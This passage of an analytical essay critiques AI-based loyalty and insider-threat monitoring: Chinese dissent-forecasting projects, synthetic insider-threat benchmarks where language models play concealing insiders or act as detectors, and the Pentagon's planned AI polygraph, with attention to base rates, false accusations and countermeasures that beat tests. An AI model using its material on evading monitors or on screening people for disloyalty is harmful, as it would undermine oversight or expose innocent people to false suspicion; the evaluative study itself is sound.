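In *The Future of China's AI-Driven Internal Security*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe a similar dependence across China. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They see AI policing as a way to work around that fragmentation, but warn that it may create new vulnerabilities.

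### Forecasting dissent

The IJOP flags people for what they have already done, while newer Chinese research aims to forecast who will become a dissident. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026), in the New York Times, reports on work by Geedge Networks, a company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. The article draws on Vanderbilt University researchers' analysis of about 100,000 leaked company documents. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, two of those researchers, Benson and Goldstein (2026), describe a monitoring system that combines internet traffic with location data.

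Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* reports that the documents show Geedge researchers in early 2024 building profiles of people's behaviour from telecommunications, social media and location data, and using AI models to classify people. The project seems to have been at the research stage, and there is no evidence that Geedge has deployed the forecasting tool. A shortage of advanced chips held the project back and forced the company to use older and weaker models, according to NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show*. That was Geedge's position in 2024, and US officials told the Times that Chinese firms are still pursuing predictive policing with domestic AI models.

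The reporting gives no accuracy figure for these forecasts. Geedge could compare them with later events only for people the state leaves alone, because if the police detain someone whom a model expects to protest, nobody learns whether that person would have protested. A good score at forecasting protests would also be weak evidence that a model could forecast refusals of an extreme order, because protests happen often enough to count and such refusals do not.

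### Measures of success for millions of people and for 20,000 officers

Without error rates, outsiders have to judge the platform by other measures, of which *coverage* is the easiest to document. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices from across China. Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026) describes a study by the research group C4ADS of more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang and other regions at the edges of Chinese control. Such records show what the state bought but not how well it works, and ChinaFile concluded that the equipment's effectiveness was uncertain.

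For a force of 20,000 officers, coverage would be nearly complete from the start, since the employer already has a full staff list. Bulletin No. 14 gives six reasons why officials had trouble checking flagged people. Five involve difficulty finding or identifying someone, for example because the person had moved away, a phone was unregistered or an identity card belonged to someone who had died. These problems would mostly disappear in an army. The sixth is the difficulty of handling public officials and students, which would be the main problem in a force made up entirely of public officials.

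The Chinese government claims *deterrence* as the result. Replying to the leak, its embassy in London said there had been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang for three years. Even if true, this doesn't show that the platform chose the right people, because detaining a large part of a population at random might also reduce violence. Wrong flags may even add to deterrence. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the ICIJ that the apparent randomness was deliberate, since people who don't know what is forbidden become afraid of everything.

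The same randomness could backfire among officers. An officer who expects to come under suspicion whatever he does has less reason to stay loyal, and he may be armed and have colleagues who feel the same. Frightened officers would also hide their doubts, which could make the force look more loyal while the ruler learns less about what they think. Counting incidents doesn't help much here either, because most armies go years without a coup attempt whether or not anyone is monitoring them.

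Whether a state can watch millions of people depends on the cost per person. Human Rights Watch quotes an official whose colleagues had worked until their eyes were red, and doubts how long the authorities could keep up so much manual checking. AI that did the checking could therefore greatly expand mass surveillance. A security force of 20,000 officers is much smaller, and 500 investigators could each follow 40 of them, which most states can afford without AI. Most of the cost of monitoring the force comes from mistakes, so a cost formula has to put a price on each missed plotter and each loyal officer wrongly removed.

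## Insider-threat benchmarks: tests built for known staff

Unlike the officials in Xinjiang, an employer knows who its people are and where to find them. But it has trouble detecting an employee who steals files, because the thief uses the same computer and password as for ordinary work. Researchers test software for detecting such employees on *insider-threat benchmarks*, which are logs and messages from an organisation, usually an invented one, in which a few employees do harm and the rest do ordinary work. The testers run the software on these records and compare the suspects it flags with an answer key.

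Insider-threat benchmarks resemble loyalty monitoring much more closely than the Hacker News searches do, mainly because the detector can compare people with their own past behaviour. But the benchmarks test how well detectors find theft, sabotage and carelessness on monitored computers, and an officer who would refuse an order may do none of these things.

### The CERT dataset

Researchers most often test insider-threat detection on the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made with the company ExactData. It contains the logins, emails, web browsing, file access and device use of fictional employees. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies from 2013 to 2025 that applied machine learning to CERT. They explain that researchers usually use synthetic records because privacy concerns and trade secrets make real ones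 scarce. CERT's makers discussed the limits of synthetic data in *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer).

The *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes* describe that version, r4.2, as a "dense needles" dataset with an unrealistically high amount of malicious activity. This high base rate will make a detector's precision look better on r4.2 than it would in an ordinary company.

The same release gave each invented employee a hidden level of job satisfaction that affects the visible records. This is the closest CERT comes to loyalty, but the designers wrote the rule connecting satisfaction with behaviour. A detector that learns to infer satisfaction from the logs has therefore learned their rule, which may not hold for real employees.

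Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, also criticizes CERT because nothing in its design prevents records from contradicting each other. The dataset has no workplace chat and no attempts to trick colleagues, and users can't generate new versions with a different company or different culprits.

Detectors may also have come to fit CERT too well. Researchers often summarise a detector with its *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

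F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is 1 when the detector flags everyone it should and nobody else, and it falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is poor. Existing detectors average 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer synthetic dataset, according to *Dataset and Source Code*, the ChimeraLog project page. The high average on CERT leaves little room to distinguish good detectors from very good ones.

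### An invented company with fixed facts

Flynt published OrgForge-IT in March 2026 to deal with these problems. Language models can write convincing office messages, but they are unreliable about facts. If a model's chat thread puts a computer failure at 3 a.m. and its support ticket puts it at 9 a.m., there is no correct time for the answer key.

In OrgForge-IT, an ordinary program simulates a company, determining each day's events and recording them in a log. Language models then write the text of messages to fit those events, but they can't change the log. The program also writes a separate answer key, hidden from the detector, that marks which records belong to a threat and what kind. The records and the answer key come from the same simulation, so they can't contradict each other. This makes the key correct about the invented company, though it doesn't make the company realistic.

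The benchmark covers 51 simulated days and 2,904 records, of which 106 (3.7%) are signs of a threat. Three employees produce those 106, and each behaves normally until a set day.

| Employee | Type | Change begins | What appears in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Negligent | Day 5 | A password or access key left in a code submission |
| Tasha | Disgruntled | Day 10 | Resentful chat messages, reading other departments' tickets, activity at odd hours |
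| Jax | Malicious | Day 18 | Seven behaviours, including bulk file copying, emails to a personal address and tricking a colleague |

Some records make detection easier than it might be elsewhere. For example, they mark logins from new devices, and the record of the last step in Jax's file theft refers back to the day the theft began.

### Same first score, different verdicts

Flynt tested ten language models in three stages. In the first, the model reads records from before the three employees change, so anyone it flags is a false alarm. In the second, called *triage*, it reads the records a week at a time and picks out any employee with at least two suspicious signs. In the third, it investigates each of them using their full history and decides whether they are innocent, suspicious or a likely threat. Jordan shows only one sign, which a separate scan is meant to catch, so the published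 scores cover only Tasha and Jax.

Eight of the ten models had the same triage score. Each picked out Tasha, Jax and an innocent colleague called Chris, which gives 100% recall, 67% precision and an F1 of 0.80. Chris came under suspicion because Jax had phoned him and, 17 minutes later, someone logged in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device.

Two of the eight, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then cleared Chris and scored a final F1 of 1.0. They compared the strange login with his normal devices and login method, and found that his usual work had continued that day, which meant that somebody else was in his account. The other six connected the phone call to the login but still counted it against him. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified that his other logins that day came from his known device, but still labeled him suspicious. The whole difference between 0.80 and 1.0 therefore comes from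 whether a model cleared Chris, who was innocent.

Models with the same final score can also differ greatly in false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B did far worse than the others at triage, but its final F1 was 0.80, the same as DeepSeek v3.2's. In the clean period, DeepSeek wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), while Llama flagged 39 (81.3%). Llama's final score was still high because the last stage discarded nearly all the innocent people it had picked out at triage. For a company, these false alarms mostly waste investigators' time, but an army with Llama's false-alarm rate would put four-fifths of its loyal officers under suspicion.

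### What two detections prove

All ten models caught both Tasha and Jax, so their recall was 100%. With only two insiders, though, the lower 95% confidence limit on recall is 22%, because a detector that finds 22% of insiders would catch two out of two about one time in 20. Testing ten models doesn't raise that limit, because they were all tested on records about the same two people. Catching Jordan as well would raise it only to 37%.

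Other tests have the same weakness. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested two models on 385 log entries, only four of which showed an insider threat. Both models found all four, which puts the one-sided 95% lower limit on recall at 47%. To support a claim of 90% recall at the same confidence level, a detector would have to catch at least 29 insiders without missing any. The false-positive rates are much more precise because they are based on 381 innocent entries. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly flagged about 10% of these and GPT-4o about 44%.

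### The employee who complains and the one who doesn't

The simulation adds passive-aggressive remarks to Tasha's messages in the office chat and rewrites Jax's in a neutral tone to remove the most obvious emotional clue. All ten models cited Tasha's change of tone as evidence, and all but GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder also cited Jax's. Flynt concludes from these two misses that the concealment works as intended.

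That conclusion is generous, given that eight models were not fooled. Some of them may also not have noticed anything in Jax's messages. At the last stage, each model receives definitions of the behaviours to look for, and one that already had strong evidence against him might have added a change of tone to the list. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

Jax's tone made no difference to the outcome. Every model flagged him, since he was also copying files in bulk and emailing data to a private address. OrgForge-IT has no employee who has only gone quiet, which is the case that matters for loyalty monitoring.

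Tasha, who steals nothing, is more like a disaffected officer. The benchmark still labels her a threat, so a model scores a point for flagging her. An army that tested detectors this way would reward them for flagging officers who complain, work odd hours and read outside their own area. Some of those officers might refuse an order, while others may complain openly because they have nothing to hide. The benchmark treats complaints as a sign of disloyalty, so it can't be used to test whether they are.

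Reading attitudes from real writing also seems harder than reading them from synthetic text. In *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, Gelman and Hastings (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 score employees' reviews of their employers from 0 (most threatening) to 1. On 385 real reviews, the models differed from a human expert by about 0.25 on average. On 385 reviews that Sonnet 3.5 had written to match a given score, they differed from that score by 0.09.

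The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model may easily recognise a sentiment that a model wrote, and the one expert had to rescore six reviews after making mistakes. The judgements are also uncertain. When a software developer wrote that no amount of money was "enough" to him, the expert rated the risk critical and both models rated it low. The review is anonymous, so nobody can check which rating was right.

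### Scoring by person instead of by day

A detector that works on known staff can measure how unusual someone's behaviour is for that particular person. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, include such a measure in their system. In simplified form it is

deviation = |current activity − the person's running average| ÷ the person's usual variation

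Suppose a clerk normally opens 20 files a day, give or take 5, and an archivist normally opens 45, give or take 5. If both open 50 files today, the clerk is above normal by 6 times the usual variation and the archivist by 1 times. The system combines this with other evidence, such as how far people depart from colleagues in the same role. It confirms an alert only if the total score is high enough and at least two kinds of evidence support it.

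Kausar and colleagues tested this approach on part of CERT r4.2, covering 252 people over 501 days. Of the 76,622 person-days in the data, 966 (1.3%) were malicious. The researchers scored the results by day, which requires flagging the right person on the right day, and by person, which counts an insider as caught after a single correct flag at any time. The table compares their system with a simpler set of rules and with Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual records.

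| | Simple rules | Isolation Forest | Two kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 79.72 | 15.08 | 6.32 |
| F1 by day | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| F1 by person | 0.491 | 0.609 | 0.675 |
| Precision by person | 32.6% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| Recall by person | 100% | 90.0% | 81.4% |

The simple rules caught every insider, but they wrongly flagged about half of the roughly 150 people in the records on an average day. Requiring two kinds of evidence cut these false alarms by 92%, but the system missed almost one insider in five.

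The three detectors also operate at different thresholds, so the table doesn't show which is best at telling insiders from everyone else. The chance that a detector gives a malicious day a higher score than an innocent one doesn't depend on the threshold. It was 0.776 for the new system and 0.774 for Isolation Forest, so much of the new system's advantage over that method may come from a stricter threshold.

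The scores by day are much lower because an insider may be active on many days, and in scoring by person, flagging any one of them counts as catching the insider. The published figures imply that the new system flagged only about a fifth of the malicious days. Scoring by person suits loyalty monitoring, since a commander removes people from their posts, but it also gives the detector hundreds of chances to flag each innocent employee. The recall figures are consistent with 70 insiders among the 252 people. If that is right, the system caught 57 of them and also flagged 42 of the 182 innocent people, or 23%. That rate would probably rise with longer monitoring, so a by-person score means little unless the testers report the monitoring period.

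It would also mean that 28% of the people in the data were insiders. If only 1% were insiders, and the detector kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall from 58% to about 3%.

CERT is synthetic, but Kausar and colleagues describe it as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and take their result on it as evidence that their method works outside their own simulation. The result shows only that the method works to some extent in a second simulated company, where F1 by person was 0.675, down from 0.898 in their own simulation.

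Their test of email filters gave stronger evidence that filters can transfer poorly. They trained a filter on Enron emails to spot suspicious messages, then tried it on synthetic emails about running technical facilities. It flagged nothing at its original threshold and everything at a very low one. It worked well only after further training on the new kind of email, when it reached an F1 of 0.974 on types of message it had not seen before.

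### Harder tests of concealment

Two newer simulations make guilty and innocent people harder to tell apart. One of them, *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), adds innocent behaviour that looks guilty, such as late-night work, bulk file operations and logins from abroad. A foreign login looks like a stolen account until the investigator considers the employee's role and habits.

One study tested five ways of organising an AI investigator on 74 types of attack. The investigators found 82–88% of the evidence, and 61–72% of what they reported was genuine. Tripling the amount of misleading innocent behaviour lowered that share only from 69% to 67% in the one design tested.

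These percentages are based on pieces of evidence, such as internet addresses and domains, so they are not comparable with the CERT study's scores, which are based on people. Many of the attacks also come from outsiders who have broken in. Each case begins with an alert that gives the investigator somewhere to start, but a ruler who wants to know which of 20,000 officers to worry about has no such alert.

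*HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) tested an insider who tries not to stand out. A language model played each of 100 employees, who exchanged messages and recorded which colleagues they suspected. In most runs one employee was secretly trying to leak information, and in some of these that employee had instructions to be cautious.

Ferrel predicted that the insider would attract more suspicion than a randomly chosen innocent colleague, but two colleagues suspected the typical innocent employee and none suspected the typical insider. A separate risk score did no better than chance, typically placing the insider around 51st out of 100.

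If this held in a real unit, asking soldiers to report suspicious colleagues would tend to produce the names of innocent people, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. Ferrel's main comparison groups insiders told to be cautious with insiders who weren't, so it can't show that caution was the cause. The risk score was already useless against the incautious insiders, so caution can't explain its failure. The simulation also failed a realism check that Ferrel had set in advance, because its messages were spread far more evenly among staff than Enron's emails. Ferrel doesn't claim that the result applies to real organisations.

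Another approach is to insert fictional malicious activity into records of real users' activity, as Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. Because the innocent behaviour is real, including its oddities, a false-positive rate from such data is more believable than one from CERT, but the malicious behaviour is still scripted.

### From thieves to officers who refuse

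How well a benchmark score predicts a system's performance at loyalty monitoring depends on what the disloyal officer does. An officer who copies secret files to pass to outsiders behaves much as Jax does, and a system that catches Jax would probably catch many such officers. The ranking of systems might carry over too, but their scores probably wouldn't, given how far the results of Kausar and colleagues fell between two simulations. None of these benchmarks measures how much more recall would fall against trained adversaries.

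A plot needs several people, but Tasha and Jax act separately, Ferrel's simulation has a single insider, and Kausar and colleagues say they did not test large-scale collusion. The evidence of a plot may be a pattern of contact between officers who have ordinary reasons to talk to one another. A detector could score perfectly on these benchmarks without having to classify such a pattern.

The skill that separated the best models from the rest in OrgForge-IT is more likely to carry over. Officers' records can also look bad for innocent reasons, such as a new posting, a family emergency or a stolen password, and checking their usual behaviour could clear them, as it cleared Chris. One innocent employee is too few to measure the skill, but a benchmark with hundreds of such cases could measure it.

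If an officer decides to refuse only when the order comes, a detector has nothing to find beforehand. No model in OrgForge-IT flagged Tasha or Jax before the day their behaviour changed. A theft detector should work this way, but the result shows that the models were reacting to conduct. High scores on these benchmarks therefore do not show that a system could predict refusals. Low scores do not rule it out, because a system might learn more from other sources, such as what officers say and how they react when questioned. None of these benchmarks includes such evidence, which the Pentagon's AI-assisted polygraph programme is meant to assess.

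## The Pentagon's AI-assisted polygraph programme

Questioning can produce evidence that computer logs don't contain, because an examiner can ask an officer about things he has kept to himself. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and the examiner looks for reactions that suggest lying. The US Department of Defense wants AI to help score these tests, in a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. The programme is for the department's own staff and job applicants, but some of the data behind the department's earlier research on AI lie detection came from the general public.

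### The budget request

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, included the programme in its fiscal year 2027 budget request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency asked for $6.42 million for that year and plans to spend between $5.65 million and $6.45 million a year up to 2031, or about $30.3 million in all. Congress had not approved the money when Inside Defense and MIT Technology Review reported on the request in September 2026. The total may grow, since the budget lists the overall cost as "continuing", as Digital Trends points out.

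DCSA wants the technology for vetting staff and for "insider threat detection". Sensors would take physiological readings without touching the person, which the agency calls "standoff sensing", and machine-learning software would turn the readings into a score. The agency hopes this will speed up tests and remove inconsistencies caused by how examiners set up the sensors. It has not announced which devices it will use. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose two firms in 2023 to develop prototypes. Presage Technologies claims that an ordinary camera can measure a person's pulse and breathing, while Altec Research's device tracks head movement, facial temperature and pore activity.

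The Pentagon calls this field "credibility assessment". A 2007 directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007), defines it as using bodily reactions and behaviour "to test the agreement between an individual's memories and statements". An officer who has leaked a document or met fellow plotters has a memory to hide, but no officer can remember refusing an order that nobody has given yet. If he were asked about such an order, even a perfect lie detector could only reveal how he expects to behave.

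### The slides and the denial

Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported that as late as July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate how trustworthy people are by analysing text, voices and faces. She cited the department's earlier statements about AI analysis of speech and sentiment, and declassified slides from 2021 to 2025 that describe models scanning spoken and written language for "deceptive speech" patterns.

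Sternstein then asked the agency about critics' objections. On 30 September it replied that its "active research and development" on modernising the polygraph did not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of facial expressions or voices. It added that it would keep watching such technologies in case they became useful.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The reply concerns current research, whereas the slides date back to 2021. The reply also did not address the models that look for deceptive patterns in language, some of which are very simple. ASIS International's *Sweet Little Lies* describes a 2022 study, meant to help with security-clearance interviews, in which the most accurate method was a machine-learning model that counted how often each of 103 participants used common words. That model is not a large language model, generates nothing and ignores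 tone of voice, so the agency could use something like it without contradicting its reply, though there is no evidence that it does.

Machine-learning scores for heart rate and breathing, which the budget request includes, are also compatible with the reply.

### Laboratory volunteers, Twitter and Reddit

According to Sternstein, the models in the slides were trained mainly on data from laboratory volunteers, with some from Twitter and Reddit. They are meant for people who hold or have applied for security clearances. Using the models on them assumes that the signs of lying in one group also appear in the other, and an evaluator would want to test that assumption first.

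A model of this type is trained on statements that researchers have labelled as true or false. Software converts each statement into numbers, such as how often certain words appear, and the model learns which numbers go with lies. The researchers then test it on statements it has not seen. If those statements come from the same pool of volunteers, a good score shows that the model has learned how these volunteers lie in this experiment, but is weak evidence that it would work on anyone else.

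Laboratory volunteers usually have little at stake, while an applicant whose career depends on the interview may be frightened even when telling the truth. The volunteer pool can also leave out the people most likely to cause false alarms. DCSA has been testing an AI voice agent that conducts security interviews, and Military Times' *How AI voicebots threaten the psyche of US service members and spies* (2025) reports that experiments with a recent prototype barred volunteers with mental disorders, whom real security interviews typically don't exclude. The agency said it wouldn't use any such system without first studying it sufficiently, and its officials wrote in 2022 that whether a security interview could be fully automated was still an open question.

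How much the Twitter and Reddit data matter depends on how researchers used them. If they used the data only to teach a model ordinary language, later training on interviews might correct any mismatch. Using the posts as examples of deceit would be riskier, because nobody knows which ones are lies except in special cases such as spam. Futurism's *False Impressions* quotes a paper that supports detecting lies from text by citing current software's ability to catch fake reviews and spam on Twitter. But a spammer repeats the same falsehood to thousands of people, while an officer hiding a foreign contact may only leave out one fact.

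The agency has at least tried one earlier detector on different groups. EyeDetect, a commercial product from Converus, uses infrared cameras to measure people's pupils and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen, then produces a credibility score. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* reports that by 2022 the agency was testing it at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where results were mixed "on personnel undergoing specialized training". That phrase could cover almost any training, so the result is weak evidence of how well EyeDetect works on people who have learned to deceive.

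DCSA then had Oak Ridge National Laboratory write a new scoring algorithm, and planned another trial on topics relevant to the Texas–Mexico border, with a different population from Oak Ridge's. This is the right kind of experiment to test whether a score still works on other people and topics, but Biometric Update gives no accuracy figures from it. Biometric Update also found nothing in federal security clearance rules that allows officials to use such a score as evidence against someone.

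### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a detector that transferred perfectly would have trouble with spies, because there are so few of them. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, worked through this problem in its 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. Its committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that 90% of the time, a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen innocent employee. The committee compared two thresholds:

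| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the first threshold, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 is, but most of the spies pass. The committee expected real screening tests to be less accurate than 0.90, and it concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". According to Stein (2025), in *Trump & Co’s Polygraph Pandemonium*, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar view in 1983.

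The Energy Department later cut back its polygraph testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing* explains that the new policy still required tests for applicants to certain high-risk positions and, every five years, for the people who held them.

The committee rated tests about a known event, such as a theft, more highly. It judged that these could separate liars from truth-tellers at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly, among people not trained to beat them. Security screening questions are vaguer because the examiner doesn't know whether anything has happened.

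### What machine learning could add

The table gives a rough idea of how much better an AI would have to be. The estimates here assume that the scores of spies and innocent employees follow bell curves of equal width, which closely reproduces the committee's figures. Raising the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.95 would cut the number of innocent people who fail from about 1,600 to about 690, if the test still caught eight of the ten spies. At 0.99, the number would be about 70. Such an improvement would change the case for screening, but DCSA has published no evidence that machine learning can achieve it.

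Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* notes that AI could help by finding patterns that examiners miss and combining several measurements into a score that is harder to manipulate. A common objection, raised by Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University Rotterdam, is that no bodily reaction is specific to lying (Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium*, summarising MIT Technology Review's report). In a 2023 article by The Intercept, a spokesman for EyeDetect replied that critics misunderstand correlation, since nobody could tell liars from truthful people without some link between lying and the body's reactions.

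He is right that a detector needs only a statistical link, but the link has to be strong enough given the base rate, and it has to hold in the people being tested. The Intercept also quotes a critic who observes that the emotion a detector measures may come from lying or from a truthful person's fear of not being believed. That fear would be more common in a real interview than in a laboratory, which would raise the false-positive rate.

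Establishing ground truth is an even harder problem. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, warns that there is no reliable standard for training the software, because nobody knows which past polygraph results were right. Researchers can use confessions as a check, but this can make a test look far better than it is. Suppose 100 people lie and the examiner catches 60 of them. He presses those 60 until 30 confess, and the 40 who passed go home. A researcher who counts only confirmed liars will find 30, all of whom failed the test, and calculate that the test caught 100% of liars when it caught 60%. Software trained on such records would learn to agree with the examiner, even when he misses liars.

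Laboratory studies avoid this problem because the experimenter knows who lied. The Pentagon can therefore test the polygraph reliably on volunteers but not on its own staff. Asking cleared staff to tell staged lies would be a compromise, though they would still have nothing real at stake.

Earlier attempts to automate lie detection are discouraging. Qubit reports that two systems, the EU-funded iBorderCtrl and the American AVATAR, quietly disappeared. *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) judged that AI lie detectors had an even weaker basis in psychology than the polygraph. They appealed to buyers anyway, because the polygraph was too slow for borders, airports and large groups. Non-contact sensors would partly remove that limit, so a tool that the Pentagon develops for its staff could later be used on the public, which would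 be the transfer problem in reverse.

DCSA already monitors clearance holders by a simpler method, continuous automated checks of criminal and other records, which replaced reviews every five or ten years. The agency says it now discovers potentially damaging information about holders of a secret clearance more than seven years sooner. That figure measures speed, not accuracy, but it shows how much an employer can do with records alone. The agency has also moved nearly $8 million, most of the eye-movement programme's funding, into a platform meant to combine alerts from these checks with insider-threat data. A weak lie-detection score might do less harm there as one signal among several, as long as officials don't treat it as proof.

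### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. Stein recounts that when a senator visited Ames in jail and asked how he had passed, he replied that "they don't work". Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, passed a polygraph in 1994, reportedly after her handlers prepared her.

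Famous cases like these can't show how often the polygraph fails, because they became famous partly through its failure and nobody can count the spies it deterred. The test has also helped catch some spies, including the CIA officer Harold Nicholson, who did badly in routine polygraphs in 1995. Those results helped lead to his arrest the following year for spying for Russia.

Experiments on countermeasures, the methods people use to beat the test, are more informative. In a 1994 study by Honts, Raskin and Kircher, 120 people from the general community took a polygraph test about a mock crime. Of the 100 guilty participants, 80 had received up to half an hour of training in countermeasures, and about half of these passed. The researchers also found the countermeasures difficult to detect. The insider-threat benchmarks use scripted concealment, whereas these participants were trying to fool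 a real examiner, with less preparation than an intelligence service would give an agent.

The National Research Council's committee took the threat of cheating seriously because people can deliberately alter every reaction that the polygraph measures, but it had little evidence about how well this works in real security screening. Critics are more confident that it works, and Wired UK's *Lie detectors are creeping into UK policing and they still don't work* (2020) called the machine "relatively easy to beat" with some training.

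In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), a commentator on security clearances defends the polygraph, arguing that even when it can't settle whether someone is truthful, it can detect attempts to cheat, and that these are a major reason people fail. He may be right about clumsy attempts, but his evidence can't include successful ones, because someone who beats the test looks just like an honest person.

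If recall among untrained volunteers is 80%, it could be much lower among the officers a ruler fears most, such as those in his own intelligence service. Non-contact sensors and combined scores might narrow the gap, but DCSA has not published a test on people with serious countermeasure training, which would be needed to measure this.

### Fifty officers and a leak

In August 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which coordinates military plans and operations, after news reports that the war with Iran had run down US stocks of munitions. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages* reports that investigators asked them whether they had disclosed classified information to the press. Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), an opinion piece, describes an earlier round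 that summer covering several dozen people, including some from US Central Command.

These tests had a better chance of working than routine screening, because investigators knew that a leak had happened and had few candidates. Salon assumes a false-positive rate of 20%, the top of the range it gives, and concludes that about ten honest people could fail. If the test also caught a leaker 80% of the time, and exactly one of the 50 was a leaker, a person who failed would have about a 7.5% chance of being the leaker. That is about 15 times the chance in the committee's first row, entirely because the base rate is higher. But if the leaker worked somewhere else, everyone who failed was innocent. The same problem arises when an investigator looks for the author of a leak among the wrong group of writers.

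Clubic reports that the American Polygraph Association claims polygraphs are 80% to 94% accurate, and that this could mean tens of thousands of false accusations in a department with 2.8 million employees. If 6% to 20% of honest people fail, testing a tenth of the staff once would produce roughly 17,000 to 56,000 false accusations.

The Pentagon did have a plan for widespread testing. In October 2025, Horton, Copp and Nakashima reported in the Washington Post on a proposal for random polygraphs in two headquarters offices with more than 5,000 staff. The Post described it as an escalation against both leakers and internal dissent. *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers*, a post on AntiPolygraph.org, a site critical of polygraphs, quotes the report.

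A false result can end a career. George Maschke, who founded the site, had held a security clearance for over 11 years when he failed an FBI polygraph in 1995. He told Undark (*Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?*, 2026) that he had answered truthfully. Clubic adds that members of minorities are more likely to appear deceptive, so a false-positive rate measured on one group of staff may not hold for another.

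### Fear of the test

Many critics doubt that investigators use the polygraph mainly to detect lies. Maschke says in AM 590 The Answer's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation* that agencies have used it since the 1990s to scare people out of talking to reporters. Oswald sees Polygraph Next as a response to the government's fear of leaks and supposed disloyalty, and thinks such tests mainly serve to intimidate people and extract confessions. O'Neill (2026), who took about a dozen polygraphs and oversaw vetting during 27 years at the CIA, writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that he thinks the test's power lies in getting people to confess. He has seen applicants volunteer minor infractions after an examiner hinted at an odd reading.

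Officials defend the tests as a duty. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Mediaite's *Leakers Tell New York Times the Pentagon Administered Polygraph Tests* said that securing classified information is critical to the safety of the country and its troops abroad. When the Department of Homeland Security faced questions about its own tests in 2025, a spokeswoman said the department "can, should, and will polygraph personnel" (Michigan Public, 2025). These statements justify protecting secrets, which few critics dispute, but don't address whether the tests identify leakers.

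A better argument for the officials is that the test can be useful without being accurate. Despite its doubts, the National Research Council's committee thought that screening probably helped deter violations and prompt admissions. It treated this usefulness as separate from whether the test can detect who is lying.

Deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, and in particular on how much they think an offence adds to their chance of failing:

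added risk = (believed recall − believed false-positive rate) × penalty for failing

An officer who believed the first row of the committee's table would expect a leak to raise his chance of failing from 16% to 80%. If he instead believed the psychologist David Lykken, who told Stein that the polygraph was little better than flipping a coin, he would see almost no added risk. An agency that relies on fear therefore has a reason not to publish its error rates, and an AI label might improve the test's reputation whether or not it improves accuracy. But convincing officers that the test catches more leakers only helps if they also believe it rarely fails loyal officers. An officer who expects to fail either way gains nothing by staying loyal, as with the unpredictable flags in Xinjiang.

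The fear also affects people who have done nothing wrong. An officer might stop voicing doubts about an order, or avoid colleagues who do, because a future examiner could ask about it. This would weaken the security forces as a check on a ruler even if the detector performed no better than chance. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would miss this effect and report that the system was harmless.

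DCSA's assurance about language models covers only its own polygraph research. Any official with access to a commercial chatbot could ask it whether an officer's interview sounded honest, and its response would depend on what it was trained to refuse and what its maker allowed.

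## What tests of AI refusals and company rules cover

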